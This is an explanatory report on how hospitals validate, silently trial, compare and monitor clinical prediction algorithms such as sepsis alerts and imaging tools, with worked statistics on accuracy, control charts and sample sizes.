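Sepsis labels could hide a similar problem. If the definition requires cultures and antibiotics, a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized doesn't count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no untreated sepsis. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in some groups, an algorithm that overlooks the same people will look accurate. Reviewers would have to check for this by reading the charts of patients whom neither the doctors nor the software flagged, which takes far longer than running a query.

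### Where a local result can mislead

Even a large sample can contain too few cases to measure an algorithm's performance precisely in a subgroup. The Boston data contain more than 30,000 hospitalizations but only 54 cases of sepsis in patients under 34, so the sensitivity of 35% in that group has a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 49%.

Retraining requires more data than testing. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters to retrain version 2 on local data. A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year would need seven years of records, and the oldest might no longer reflect its current patients. All four health systems in the largest test of version 2 had retrained it, so their results may not apply to hospitals that can't.

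Clinicians may also disagree with the label that analysts treat as the truth. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports on 153 clinicians at three medical centers who read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Most validations would count an alert three hours before that point as early, but it would come four hours after these clinicians, on average, wanted to start treatment.

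Publication bias is harder to judge. Patel and colleagues think that hospitals may be less likely to publish unfavorable results, which would make the pooled figures too high. For a famous commercial product, the opposite bias seems just as likely, because journals will be more interested in a finding that a widely used alert doesn't work than in a finding that it does. Patel and colleagues also excluded preprints, such as the Colorado one that Epic cited in its defense. Either way, the published tests come mostly from hospitals with researchers on staff.

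### Local tests or larger shared ones

Patel and colleagues conclude from the variation between sites that each hospital should at least run a tool silently before using it, budget for a full local validation and continued checks, and consider retraining the tool. Wong and colleagues also want every adopter of version 2 to verify it locally. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study argued that health systems should employ data scientists for this work, much as they already support clinicians in adapting national guidelines to local patients. Hospitals also have to repeat local tests after a new version, a new scanner or a major change in their patients.

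Only a test across many hospitals can collect enough cases to study young patients or small ethnic groups, or show that a model fails at a certain kind of hospital. It also applies one definition of sepsis to every hospital. When each hospital picks its own, a model may get a high AUROC because the definition suits it, and a hospital that has already paid for the alert has some reason to choose such a definition.

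The two approaches can be combined, as they were in the test of version 2. Each of the four health systems ran the same analysis on its own records, and the team pooled only the results, so no patient data left any site. This gave each system its own threshold and gave other hospitals a range to expect. A vendor could write such an analysis once and supply it with the software, although someone independent should choose the definitions.

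A small hospital will probably have to borrow most of its evidence. It can look for published results from similar hospitals, then use its own records for questions that need few sepsis cases, such as how many alerts a shift would produce and whether any inputs are blank. But it is hard to know which hospitals are similar. Futoma (2021) noted that there was little research on what makes a prediction model carry over from one place to another. Some studies have tested models outside large academic centers. For example, *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke's sepsis model in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. But the main tests of Epic's version 2 all took place at big-city or university-based systems, so a 25-bed rural hospital would find no close match among them.

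## Silent trials and live comparisons

An algorithm that did well on past records can still fail when first used, because the live software may feed it different data. A silent trial, in which the algorithm runs on live data but staff can't see its output, lets a hospital find such faults before go-live. Once staff can see the output, the hospital can test whether the algorithm helps patients by comparing those treated with and without it, but few published studies do this.

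### Building a silent trial

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes the software Stanford wrote for running models on live records. The data team first chooses what will trigger the model, which can be an event, such as a doctor signing an order, or a timer, so that every patient on a ward is scored every 15 minutes, for example. The trigger determines which patients get a score, so it has to match the way analysts chose patients for the earlier test. The software then collects the inputs from the live record, calculates the score and stores both with the time. Nobody on the ward sees the score. Once enough time has passed for the outcome to occur, a second program looks it up and attaches it to the stored score. Analysts can then calculate the same accuracy figures as in a local validation.

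Stanford's researchers train their models on a research database that is several processing steps away from the live record, so data-mapping errors are easy to make. A silent trial can expose these errors. It can also expose inputs that appear in past records but would arrive too late for a live model, such as a diagnosis that the doctor entered hours after the model needed it. Analysts may also have selected patients using information that a live algorithm doesn't have when a patient arrives, for example by excluding everyone who went home within a day.

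The Stanford team ran 12 models silently for five weeks in January and February 2023. When a doctor ordered a blood test, each model predicted whether the result would be abnormal, with the aim of reducing needless tests. All 12 had a lower AUROC on live data than on past records. The drop ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium (from 0.79 to 0.71) and averaged about 0.05.

Corbin and colleagues suggest changes in patients, missing inputs and imperfect matching as causes, but they don't estimate how much each contributed. The past records ran only to 2021, and patients in the live magnesium test were nine years older on average, so a test on newer records might have shown part of the drop. Corbin and colleagues recommend that hospitals base the final decision to go live on the silent results.

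### A kidney model that flagged every scan

At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, a silent trial caught a much worse failure. Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. It may resolve without treatment or require surgery, and doctors often follow these children with ultrasound scans for several years. Researchers there trained a model to predict from the scans which kidneys would need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial that followed.

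The past data contained 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. The team held back a random fifth of the scans from training, and the model's AUROC on these was 0.90. From August to December 2020, the clinic treated children as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the children's new scans and later recorded who had surgery. The AUROC on these 523 scans was 0.50, no better than guessing. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100%.

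The researchers tested three possible explanations in turn. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right (42%, up from 36%), and the images looked different.

| Version of the model | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-back past scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
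| Age and side of kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Image format also corrected | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained with the first trial's scans | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The model performed worse mainly because the new images were PNG files, whereas the original images were JPEGs. Putting the new images through the same cropping and brightness steps as the original ones didn't help until the team also saved them as JPEGs and reloaded them. A larger test on the original images could not have revealed this fault, because they were all JPEGs.

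The 0.85 is slightly inflated because the team chose the correction by testing changes on those same scans. The second silent trial, with 711 new scans, is a fairer test. Its AUROC matched the original result but its specificity didn't, and the final model still flagged almost half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. The team had set the threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, but it caught 97%, so a higher threshold would probably have removed some false alarms.

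Kwong and colleagues also checked subgroups and concluded that the model was safe for all of them, with sensitivity above 90% and specificity above 50%. But their table shows a specificity of 48% for children with swelling on the left side. The sensitivity of 100% for girls is based on only six scans, and the 100% for children with both kidneys swollen is based on one. Groups this small can't show that the model is safe, even in an otherwise unusually thorough trial.

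The team also surveyed families during the silent period. Of the 44 who replied, 68% supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor.

### A blood-culture model that stayed stable

Silent trials sometimes confirm earlier results. Amsterdam University Medical Centers had a model that predicts whether a blood culture will grow bacteria, so that doctors can skip the test in low-risk patients. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) reports how the model performed while it ran unseen in the emergency department's records from October 2021 to September 2022. Across 3,035 visits, its average AUROC was 0.78, in line with the 0.75 to 0.81 from earlier tests.

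The conditions had changed a good deal. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data, and the share of patients admitted to the hospital fell over the year. Positive cultures were also more common, at 13.4% compared with 11.5% in the training data.

To look for drift, the team plotted each month's accuracy on a control chart, which has upper and lower limits calculated from how much the figure normally varies. A point outside the limits suggests that something has changed. No month's accuracy fell outside them. But the monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, and with only about 34 positive cultures a month, chance alone can move it by almost 0.1 in either direction. A collapse like the one in Toronto would have shown up on the chart, but a modest decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

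Schinkel and colleagues also take the model's Brier score of 0.10 as a sign of good calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a positive culture, 0 for a negative one), so lower is better. Assigning every patient the average risk of 13.4%, without any model, would have scored about 0.12, so 0.10 is only a little better. It is also weak evidence of whether patients with a predicted risk of 30% actually have a 30% risk.

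Another weakness is that the team analyzed the last prediction of each stay, although the model updated its prediction every 20 minutes. A doctor has to decide about the culture earlier, when fewer results are available and the prediction may be less accurate.

Stable accuracy in a silent trial may not last after go-live. In *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department*, the developers predicted that doctors would use the model on a wider range of patients once they could see it, which would change the rate of positive cultures. The silent results suggested that hospitals could avoid about 30% of cultures. *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning* describes the randomized non-inferiority trial that the developers planned to find out whether doctors can do so safely. Such a trial tests whether patients fare no worse than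 under usual care by more than a margin set in advance.

### How much the practice varies

The Toronto and Amsterdam teams both waited for real outcomes and published figures that outsiders can check, but other teams do much less. Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and colleagues reviewed published silent trials from around the world and found that teams varied hugely in how they ran them and what they measured. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some teams reported measures of no clinical use, while others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist, and even the name varies. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence in context* that "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" can all mean the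 same thing. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the Toronto study and Tikhomirov's review, leads a project to write guidance and wants silent trials to become mandatory.

At UC San Diego Health, doctors reviewed a sepsis model's hidden alerts as they appeared and judged whether each was accurate and useful. The team adjusted the algorithm in response, according to Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. Doctors can quickly find late alerts this way, but they are less likely to find patients the model missed, since those patients produce no alert to review. Hospitals that say they have run a silent trial may have run this kind or another.

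*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation of chest X-ray software. The software ran in shadow mode, so hospital governance teams could approve the work as a service evaluation. The evaluators reviewed the anonymized output afterwards. Hiding the output protects patients from the software's mistakes, but it raises an ethical problem because nobody acts at the time if the software spots a tumor that the radiologist missed. With anonymized data, it may be hard to find that patient later. A hospital should decide before the trial starts whether someone will check for such cases and how quickly.

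Six Canadian institutions have installed PACS-AI, an open-source platform for running image-reading models inside a hospital. Every model has to pass a silent stage before clinicians see its output. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that found basic defects before that stage, in tools that had not reached clinicians. The heart-ultrasound tools lacked the component that identifies which view of the heart an image shows. One tool's fact sheet named the wrong type of scan, and several tools were missing the file that contains the trained model.

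Running the models on every eligible study revealed a different kind of failure. In June and July 2026, three models for reading angiograms (X-ray videos of the heart's arteries) ran automatically at the Montreal Heart Institute. Of 607 jobs, 92 (15%) failed, all because the study that the platform retrieved contained no suitable images. The platform shows clinicians why a result is missing. These figures come from routine running and not from the silent stage alone, but a silent trial can count the same failures in advance. A test on past records may miss them if analysts include only patients with usable images.

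### Randomized trials of sepsis alerts

A silent trial can't show whether an algorithm saves staff time or changes their decisions, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out for software that reads tissue slides. Measuring those effects requires a study in which staff see the output. Only three of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorized by early December 2025 had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). Sepsis alerts have a somewhat better record, with three of 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* measuring what happened to patients or their care.

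From August to December 2019, MetroHealth in Cleveland ran one of the few randomized trials, described in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). Emergency patients received either standard sepsis care or the same care plus a flag in the record when the sepsis score was high and a message to the department's pharmacist. Patients were assigned at random, so season, staffing and other projects affected both groups equally.

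The study included 598 patients. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The use of antibiotics and fluids did not differ. A gain of about a day and a half out of the hospital is surprisingly large for antibiotics given 42 minutes earlier. The trial was small and took place in one department, so the true effect may well be smaller. It also can't show whether the flag would have worked without the pharmacist.

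According to Boussina and colleagues, that trial used Epic's score. The dates mean it was version 1, which did poorly on Michigan's records. A mediocre score can still speed up care if it reaches someone who can act on it.

A Thai hospital tested a different alert in a cluster-randomized trial, which assigns groups of patients instead of individuals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that, among 574 patients with sepsis, 68.4% of those in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of those in the group without it. The evidence is weaker than the reported P value of 0.04 suggests, because that is the value one gets by treating every patient as independent. Patients in the same group tend to resemble each other, and accounting for that usually increases the uncertainty.

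Neither trial was large enough to settle whether alerts prevent deaths. A trial that randomizes individuals needs about 13,500 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%. This is a good reason to measure the time to antibiotics instead, although faster antibiotics don't guarantee that more patients survive.

### Why an accurate alert may not help

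The Thai model had an AUROC of 0.93, far above most results for Epic's version 1, but it cut the median time to antibiotics by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. Cleveland's alert cut it by 42 minutes. The comparison is rough because the two hospitals treated different patients, but the Thai hospital was already fast and had little room to improve.

An alert flags some patients who are already receiving treatment, and staff won't act on every alert for the others. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and an alert with a sensitivity of 80% flags 80 of them. If doctors have already started treating 50 of the 80, the alert can lead to earlier treatment only for the other 30. If staff act on half of those 30 alerts, 15 patients get treatment sooner. If earlier treatment saves one in 25 of them, the alert prevents 0.6 deaths per 100 patients with sepsis. If the other proportions stayed the same, raising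 the sensitivity to 90% would prevent less than 0.1 additional deaths per 100 patients, while getting staff to act on every alert would double the number of deaths prevented.

Staff sometimes dismiss correct alerts. In San Diego, nurses marked some patients who had sepsis as "no infection suspected", which muted the alert for eight hours. The model predicted sepsis only four hours ahead, so one wrong dismissal could silence the alert for that whole period.

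An alert also adds little when staff already know what it reports. One of the Montreal models grades how well the right side of the heart is pumping. With its help, medical students' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 64.0%, but cardiologists' rose only from 72.1% to 77.6%. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* (Suttapanit, Dangprasert and colleagues, 2022) found that switching to a new screening score at a Bangkok hospital did not get antibiotics to patients sooner. The emergency department had already been screening for sepsis, so the new score may have added little to what staff would have noticed anyway.

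Even when staff believe an alert and learn something from it, they may have no effective response, and improving the algorithm won't fix that. In Stanford's simulations of the artery-disease model, for example, flagged patients only joined a queue for fully booked specialists. A deterioration alert is equally useless if the intensive care unit has no free bed and the ward can offer no other treatment.

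### What before-and-after studies can't exclude

Most hospitals that measure an algorithm's benefit compare patients from before it went live with patients from afterwards. The best-known example is COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, which went live in two emergency departments in December 2022. Each hour it estimates the risk that a patient will develop sepsis within four hours. It gives no prediction if a patient's data differ too much from its training data, which reduces false alarms. A nurse who opens a high-risk patient's chart sees the alert and can message the doctor from it. Each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month on average and chose to notify the doctor immediately in more than half of cases.

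Boussina and colleagues report that the COMPOSER alert was associated with a fall of 1.9 percentage points in the death rate among patients with sepsis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths in five months. The death rate was 10.3% among 5,065 patients before the alert went live and 9.5% among 1,152 patients afterwards, a difference of 0.8 points that could easily be due to chance. The 1.9-point figure compares 9.5% with 11.4%, the rate that a statistical model predicted for those months without the alert.

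That prediction is reasonable, because sepsis is deadlier in winter and the five months ran from December to April. The statistical model also adjusted for patient numbers, age, severity and COVID-19. But its data included only two earlier winters, both during the pandemic, and more than half of the claimed benefit depends on the prediction.

Another difficulty is that the number of patients with sepsis rose from about 7.2 a day before go-live to 7.9 a day afterwards, while deaths stayed at roughly 0.75 a day. The team's definition of sepsis required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, so the alert could have added milder cases to the count by prompting more cultures and antibiotics. That would have lowered the death rate without saving anyone's life. The typical severity of illness was the same in both periods, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Winter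 infections could also explain the rise, and a before-and-after study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the alert from the effects of the preparation and feedback that came with it. The hospital spent about six months preparing, with staff surveys and teaching sessions, and gave nurses frequent feedback on COMPOSER. Boussina and colleagues say that no other quality project ran at the same time, but the teaching alone may have made nurses more watchful for sepsis, and five months is too short to show whether the effect lasted. They also found that patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse notified the doctor, but nurses presumably do this for the patients who look sickest, and those patients would get antibiotics quickly anyway.

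The improvement in care is more convincing than the reduction in deaths. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended tests and treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%. The predicted share without the alert was 48.4%, so this result hardly depends on the statistical model. The share also rose in both departments, whereas deaths fell significantly in only one. The team did not measure how many patients received unnecessary antibiotics because of a false sepsis alarm.

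A study of another sepsis alert, TREWS, covered 590,736 patients at five hospitals but has a similar weakness. Deaths were lower when a clinician confirmed the alert. However, doctors may confirm alerts fastest when the diagnosis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and those patients would tend to do better regardless of the software. Every patient in the main analysis had an alert, so the study did not compare patients with and without alerts.

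A before-and-after study is stronger if it includes a comparison group that never gets the alert. Verma and colleagues used such a group in Toronto to evaluate CHARTWatch, which warns staff on general medicine wards that a patient is likely to deteriorate. They compared 13,649 admissions to those wards, before and after the alerts began, with 8,470 admissions to specialist medical wards that had no alerts, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

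The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison wards from the change on the alert wards. If deaths fell from 3.0% to 2.4% where staff had the alert and from 3.0% to 2.7% where they did not, the estimated effect of the alert would be a drop of 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.6. This removes the effect of anything that changed across the whole hospital, such as a milder flu season, but not the effect of a change on the alert wards alone, such as a new head nurse. The CHARTWatch estimate was also imprecise, even with more than 22,000 admissions, so it can't establish whether the alerts prevented deaths.

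| Algorithm | Comparison | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis flag with pharmacist message, Cleveland | Randomized patients | 598 patients | Antibiotics 42 minutes sooner |
| Sepsis alert, Thailand | Randomized groups of patients | 574 patients | 8 points more treated within an hour |
| COMPOSER, San Diego | Before and after | 6,217 patients | Deaths 0.8 points lower, or 1.9 below the predicted rate |
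| CHARTWatch, Toronto | Before and after, with comparison wards | 22,119 admissions | Effect on deaths uncertain |

A hospital can get better evidence than a before-and-after study provides without running a large research trial. Cleveland's trial was a quality improvement project that took five months. Stanford's software can show or hide predictions at random, so a hospital could hide a new alert for half of its patients until it has enough results to compare the two groups. This is much harder to arrange once the alert is standard on every ward.

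Corbin and colleagues also suggest comparing patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. If the threshold is 25, patients who score 24 and 25 are almost equally ill, but only those who score 25 get the alert, so a clear difference in their care probably comes from the alert. This costs almost nothing because the hospital already has the scores. But it measures the benefit only for patients near the threshold, and a small hospital may need years to see enough of them.

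## Monitoring after go-live

A silent trial or live comparison lasts a few weeks or months, but the alert may then run for years. In that time, the hospital may buy new scanners, doctors may change which tests they order, and the developer may send updates. Monitoring is meant to catch the faults that result. This is harder once staff act on the alerts, because their actions change the outcomes that analysts would use to measure accuracy.

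### What a hospital can watch

Some faults show up within a day at almost no cost. Others take years of chart review to detect.

| What to watch | A typical question | Delay | Labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the software runs | Did every eligible patient get a score? | Minutes to a day | Little once automated |
| Inputs | Are more lactate results missing than last month? | Days | Little until something changes |
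| Scores | Has the share of patients above the threshold jumped? | Days | Little until something changes |
| Staff response | How many alerts do nurses open, dismiss or act on? | Days to weeks | Little for counts, more to find the reasons |
| Accuracy | How many flagged patients had the condition? | Days to months | Often chart review |
| Calibration | Do 20 in 100 patients with a 20% risk develop it? | Months | As for accuracy, with more patients |
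| Subgroups | Does the alert miss more cases in younger patients? | Months to years | As for accuracy, within each group |
| Patient outcomes | Do fewer patients die? | Months to years | A comparison group and a statistician |

Analysts can check runs, inputs and scores quickly because they don't need to know what happened to any patient. But a change in these measures can have several causes. If the share of patients above the threshold jumps from 5% to 12% overnight, the cause could be a broken input, a new software version or a flu outbreak, in which case the alert may be working properly.

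To measure an algorithm's accuracy, the hospital has to wait for each patient's outcome and then determine what it was. A database query is enough if the condition is defined by laboratory results and orders. Otherwise a clinician has to read the charts, which takes about 78 hours for 470 charts at ten minutes each.

Sensitivity takes much more work to monitor than PPV, because reviewers have to look for missed cases among patients without an alert, while PPV requires only the charts of flagged patients. In the 2021 Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model, about 5% of the patients without an alert had sepsis, so reviewers would have had to read about 930 of those patients' charts to find 50 missed cases.

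### Control limits and alarms

Figures go up and down by chance, so a hospital needs a rule for when to investigate. The standard tool is the control chart, which the Amsterdam team used in its silent trial. The hospital investigates when a figure falls outside the chart's limits, which are usually three standard deviations above and below the average.

If a sepsis alert fires 100 times in an average week and the alerts are independent of each other, the standard deviation of the weekly count is the square root of 100, or 10. Limits set three standard deviations from the average are then 70 and 130, and chance alone would push the count outside them about once in 370 weeks. With limits of two standard deviations (80 and 120), that would happen about once in 22 weeks.

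Tighter limits catch real changes sooner but cause more false alarms. A hospital with ten algorithms and four charts for each has 40 new points to check every week. With limits at two standard deviations, it would get almost two false alarms a week, compared with one every nine weeks at three. The algorithms' alerts also come in clusters, since one very sick patient can trigger several, so limits calculated from the hospital's own past weeks are safer than limits from a formula.

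Control charts work less well for accuracy. The standard deviation of a percentage is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the expected value and *n* is the number of cases reviewed. If PPV is normally 12% and clinicians review 50 alerts a month, the standard deviation is 4.6 percentage points and the lower limit is below zero, so PPV would stay within the limits even if every alert that month were wrong. With 300 reviewed alerts a month, the limits would be 6.4% and 17.6%.

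A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding slow declines. It adds up each month's shortfall from the expected value, so several slightly bad months in a row can raise an alarm even if none would alone.

The hospital also has to decide how large a drop in performance matters. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose setting a tolerance in advance and testing whether performance has dropped by more than that. Testing for any drop at all would raise alarms about trivial changes, because with enough patients even a fall in AUROC from 0.800 to 0.798 is statistically significant. They also want every monitoring method to have stated rates of false alarms and missed problems. They acknowledge that the outcome data needed are often late, expensive or missing, and list this as an open problem.

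### How long it takes to notice a fall in PPV

Imagine a sepsis alert whose PPV was 12% at go-live. The hospital wants to know if it falls to 8%, at which point staff would answer about 12 alerts to find one case instead of about eight. The number of reviewed alerts it needs is roughly

*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₀ is the old PPV and *p*₁ the new one. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With 0.12 and 0.08, the answer is about 470.

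A hospital that reviews ten alerts a day reaches the required 470 in 47 days. A hospital with only three alerts a week needs three years, and even then has a one in five chance of missing the decline. Testing only for a decline, not an improvement, reduces the required number to about 365, which still takes the second hospital more than two years.

The formula also assumes that the hospital knows the original 12% exactly. If that figure comes from a sample too, the hospital needs about 880 reviewed alerts from before the drop and another 880 from after it. A larger drop is much easier to detect. About 100 alerts are enough to detect a drop from 12% to 4%, and collecting that many takes ten days at the busy hospital and eight months at the small one.

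A small hospital therefore can't rely on its own PPV to detect a moderate decline. It can still count missing inputs and failed runs every day, and pool its reviewed alerts with those of similar hospitals that use the same version.

### Faults that stopped the software at the Mayo Clinic

Published evidence from live monitoring is scarce. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) screened 628 records and included 18 studies. They don't say how many involved live monitoring, but judging by their descriptions, only three tracked how tools performed while staff were using the output. The others include simulations, governance studies, and silent trials such as those of the kidney and blood-culture models. No trial had tested whether any way of monitoring improves care.

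The fullest of the three descriptions of routine monitoring comes from the Mayo Clinic. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a radiology team there looks after 17 algorithms that Mayo built itself. Most outline organs, arteries or tumors on scans, and all 17 together run more than 10,000 times a week. Mayo formed the team in 2019, but systematic monitoring began only in spring 2024. Before then, the team often learned about a fault from a radiologist who was waiting for a missing result.

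The team now monitors its algorithms daily, weekly and yearly. Every day, software emails IT staff about crashes and high memory use, and anyone who sees a wrong result can file a ticket. Every week, the team looks at control charts of runs, failures, patient characteristics and scanner settings. It bases the limits for run counts on previous calendar years, and the limits for patient characteristics and scanner settings on the data used to develop the algorithm. A scanner model that is new to the algorithm triggers an alert. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm in depth and asks its users for feedback.

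The team found two faults with the simplest check, counting weekly runs. An algorithm that maps nerve fibers in the brain fell from about 29 runs a week to none because someone had changed the label that the routing software used to pick out the relevant MRI scans. IT staff ran the algorithm on request until the team had updated the routing rules. An algorithm that outlines the prostate for radiation treatment also fell to zero runs after changes to the IT systems. The team retired it after learning that another model already did the same job.

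A count of zero is less informative for rarely used tools. Three of Mayo's algorithms run three or four times a week. If suitable scans arrive at random, an algorithm that averages three runs a week will have no runs in about one week in 20, even when nothing is wrong.

A third fault took much longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the neck and brain kept crashing, and specialists then had to draw the arteries from scratch, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. Each support ticket looked like a separate problem. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5% because it still included the earlier, better months.

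During the annual review, the team compared scans the algorithm had failed to process with those it had processed successfully. Most of the failures came from new photon-counting CT scanners, whose images were often too large or too thinly sliced for the algorithm. Some analyses ran for more than an hour before crashing, longer than a specialist needed to do the job by hand. The team blocked such images and developed a new model that could handle them.

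Cook and colleagues also found it surprisingly hard to tell whether anyone uses an algorithm. The number of runs overstates use because many algorithms run automatically, whether or not a radiologist looks at the result. Radiologists can also read a result without clicking to accept or reject it, so counting those clicks understates use. One spike in clicks came from a new user who wanted kidney-stone measurements and was also responding to body-composition results by mistake. Accepted results can enter the patient's record, so the team changed its training materials.

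The paper gives no figures for accuracy over time. The team learns about wrong outlines mainly from tickets, and it keeps the corrected versions of only three algorithms' outlines for comparison. Mayo's monitoring is clearly good at finding software that has stopped or crashed, but there is much less evidence that it would find an algorithm that keeps running while getting slightly worse.

### Checking a brain-hemorrhage tool against radiologists' reports

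For algorithms that read medical images, the radiologist's report provides an easy but imperfect check on accuracy. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that comparing the algorithm's output with the report by hand was fairly common because it is simple. Ten participants were not monitoring at all, mostly because their tools were still in early testing.

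*Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection* (Rohren and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether a language model could do the comparison. The study covered 332,809 head CT scans from 37 American radiology practices between December 2023 and May 2024. A commercial tool from Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of them as showing bleeding. GPT-4 Turbo read the summary section of the radiologists' reports and recorded whether the radiologist had found a bleed. Radiologists who couldn't see the tool's output then re-read 200 randomly chosen flagged scans.

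The language model misread only one of the 200 reports, in which the radiologist had described the bleed outside the summary section. This accuracy makes it practical to use the model to compare thousands of flags with reports. False alarms were more likely on scans with artifacts (streaks or blurs that aren't part of the patient's anatomy), and their odds were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on GE ones. A practice with both brands could use this to decide which flags to distrust. The sevenfold estimate is rough, though, because the study counted only 71 false alarms. If all 71 were among the 200 scans, as seems likely, roughly two in three flags were correct.

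In seven of the scans, the tool correctly flagged a bleed that the original radiologist had missed, mostly during night shifts in emergency departments. Comparing flags only with the reports would have counted all seven as false alarms. In another case, the radiologist accepted an incorrect flag, which the comparison would have counted as correct. This comparison is least reliable when staff rely heavily on the software, because their reports then repeat more of its mistakes.

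The study also can't show how many bleeds the tool missed, because the radiologists re-read only flagged scans. The finding that radiologists using the tool caught 93.6% of bleeds therefore applies only to flagged scans. A hospital that copies the method should add a random sample of unflagged scans, even though most will be normal.

### A manufacturer that monitors its own skin-cancer tool

DERM is software that classifies close-up photographs of skin lesions. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports how it performed at two English hospital trusts, Birmingham and West Suffolk, from July 2021 to October 2022. The manufacturer, Skin Analytics, ran the monitoring program and some of its staff co-wrote the paper, so the company has an interest in good results. But many manufacturers publish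 nothing comparable. According to a review that Dolin and colleagues cite, only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after launch.

If DERM classified all of a patient's lesions as harmless, it marked the patient for discharge from the urgent cancer pathway. A dermatologist working with Skin Analytics then reviewed the case within 48 hours and could send the patient to the hospital. The company replaced version A of DERM with version B in April 2022. The results cover 8,571 lesions with a final diagnosis.

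| | A, Birmingham | A, West Suffolk | B, Birmingham | B, West Suffolk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that DERM labeled as cancer | 96.0% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 100% |
| All lesions needing referral that DERM referred | 93.4% | 94.9% | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Harmless lesions that DERM cleared | 49.4% | 40.7% | 73.4% | 70.1% |

Version B cleared many more harmless lesions and referred every cancer. But it wrongly labeled about 12% of the lesions needing referral as harmless, up from about 6%. These were all precancerous or atypical lesions, so the trade-off may well be worthwhile. The paper's abstract reports the improvement on harmless lesions but not the increase in missed referrals.

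The two versions are also hard to compare. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out in a commentary that the algorithm changed partway through the data collection. The mix of lesions changed too, and at Birmingham cancers made up 16% of lesions with a final diagnosis under version A and 7% under version B.

The second read by dermatologists was the most informative part of the monitoring. They overturned 583 of version A's 1,561 discharge recommendations, and 12 of those patients turned out to have skin cancer. They overturned 734 of version B's 1,783 and found no cancers. Thomas and colleagues conclude that hospitals can safely drop the second read. But even if the dermatologists caught every cancer, finding none in 1,783 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about one cancer in 600 discharge recommendations. Dropping the second read would also remove the main way to discover missed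 cancers. A hospital would depend on patients coming back with the same lesion, possibly months later and at a different clinic. It would be safer to keep reviewing a random sample of these cases.

When the company finds a missed cancer, three dermatologists and an AI expert examine the images and the laboratory report. They decide whether the lesion was unsuitable for DERM or looked unusual, or whether the software was at fault. Routine audits also found that staff had taken some photographs with an unapproved lens, a problem that the accuracy figures alone would not have shown.

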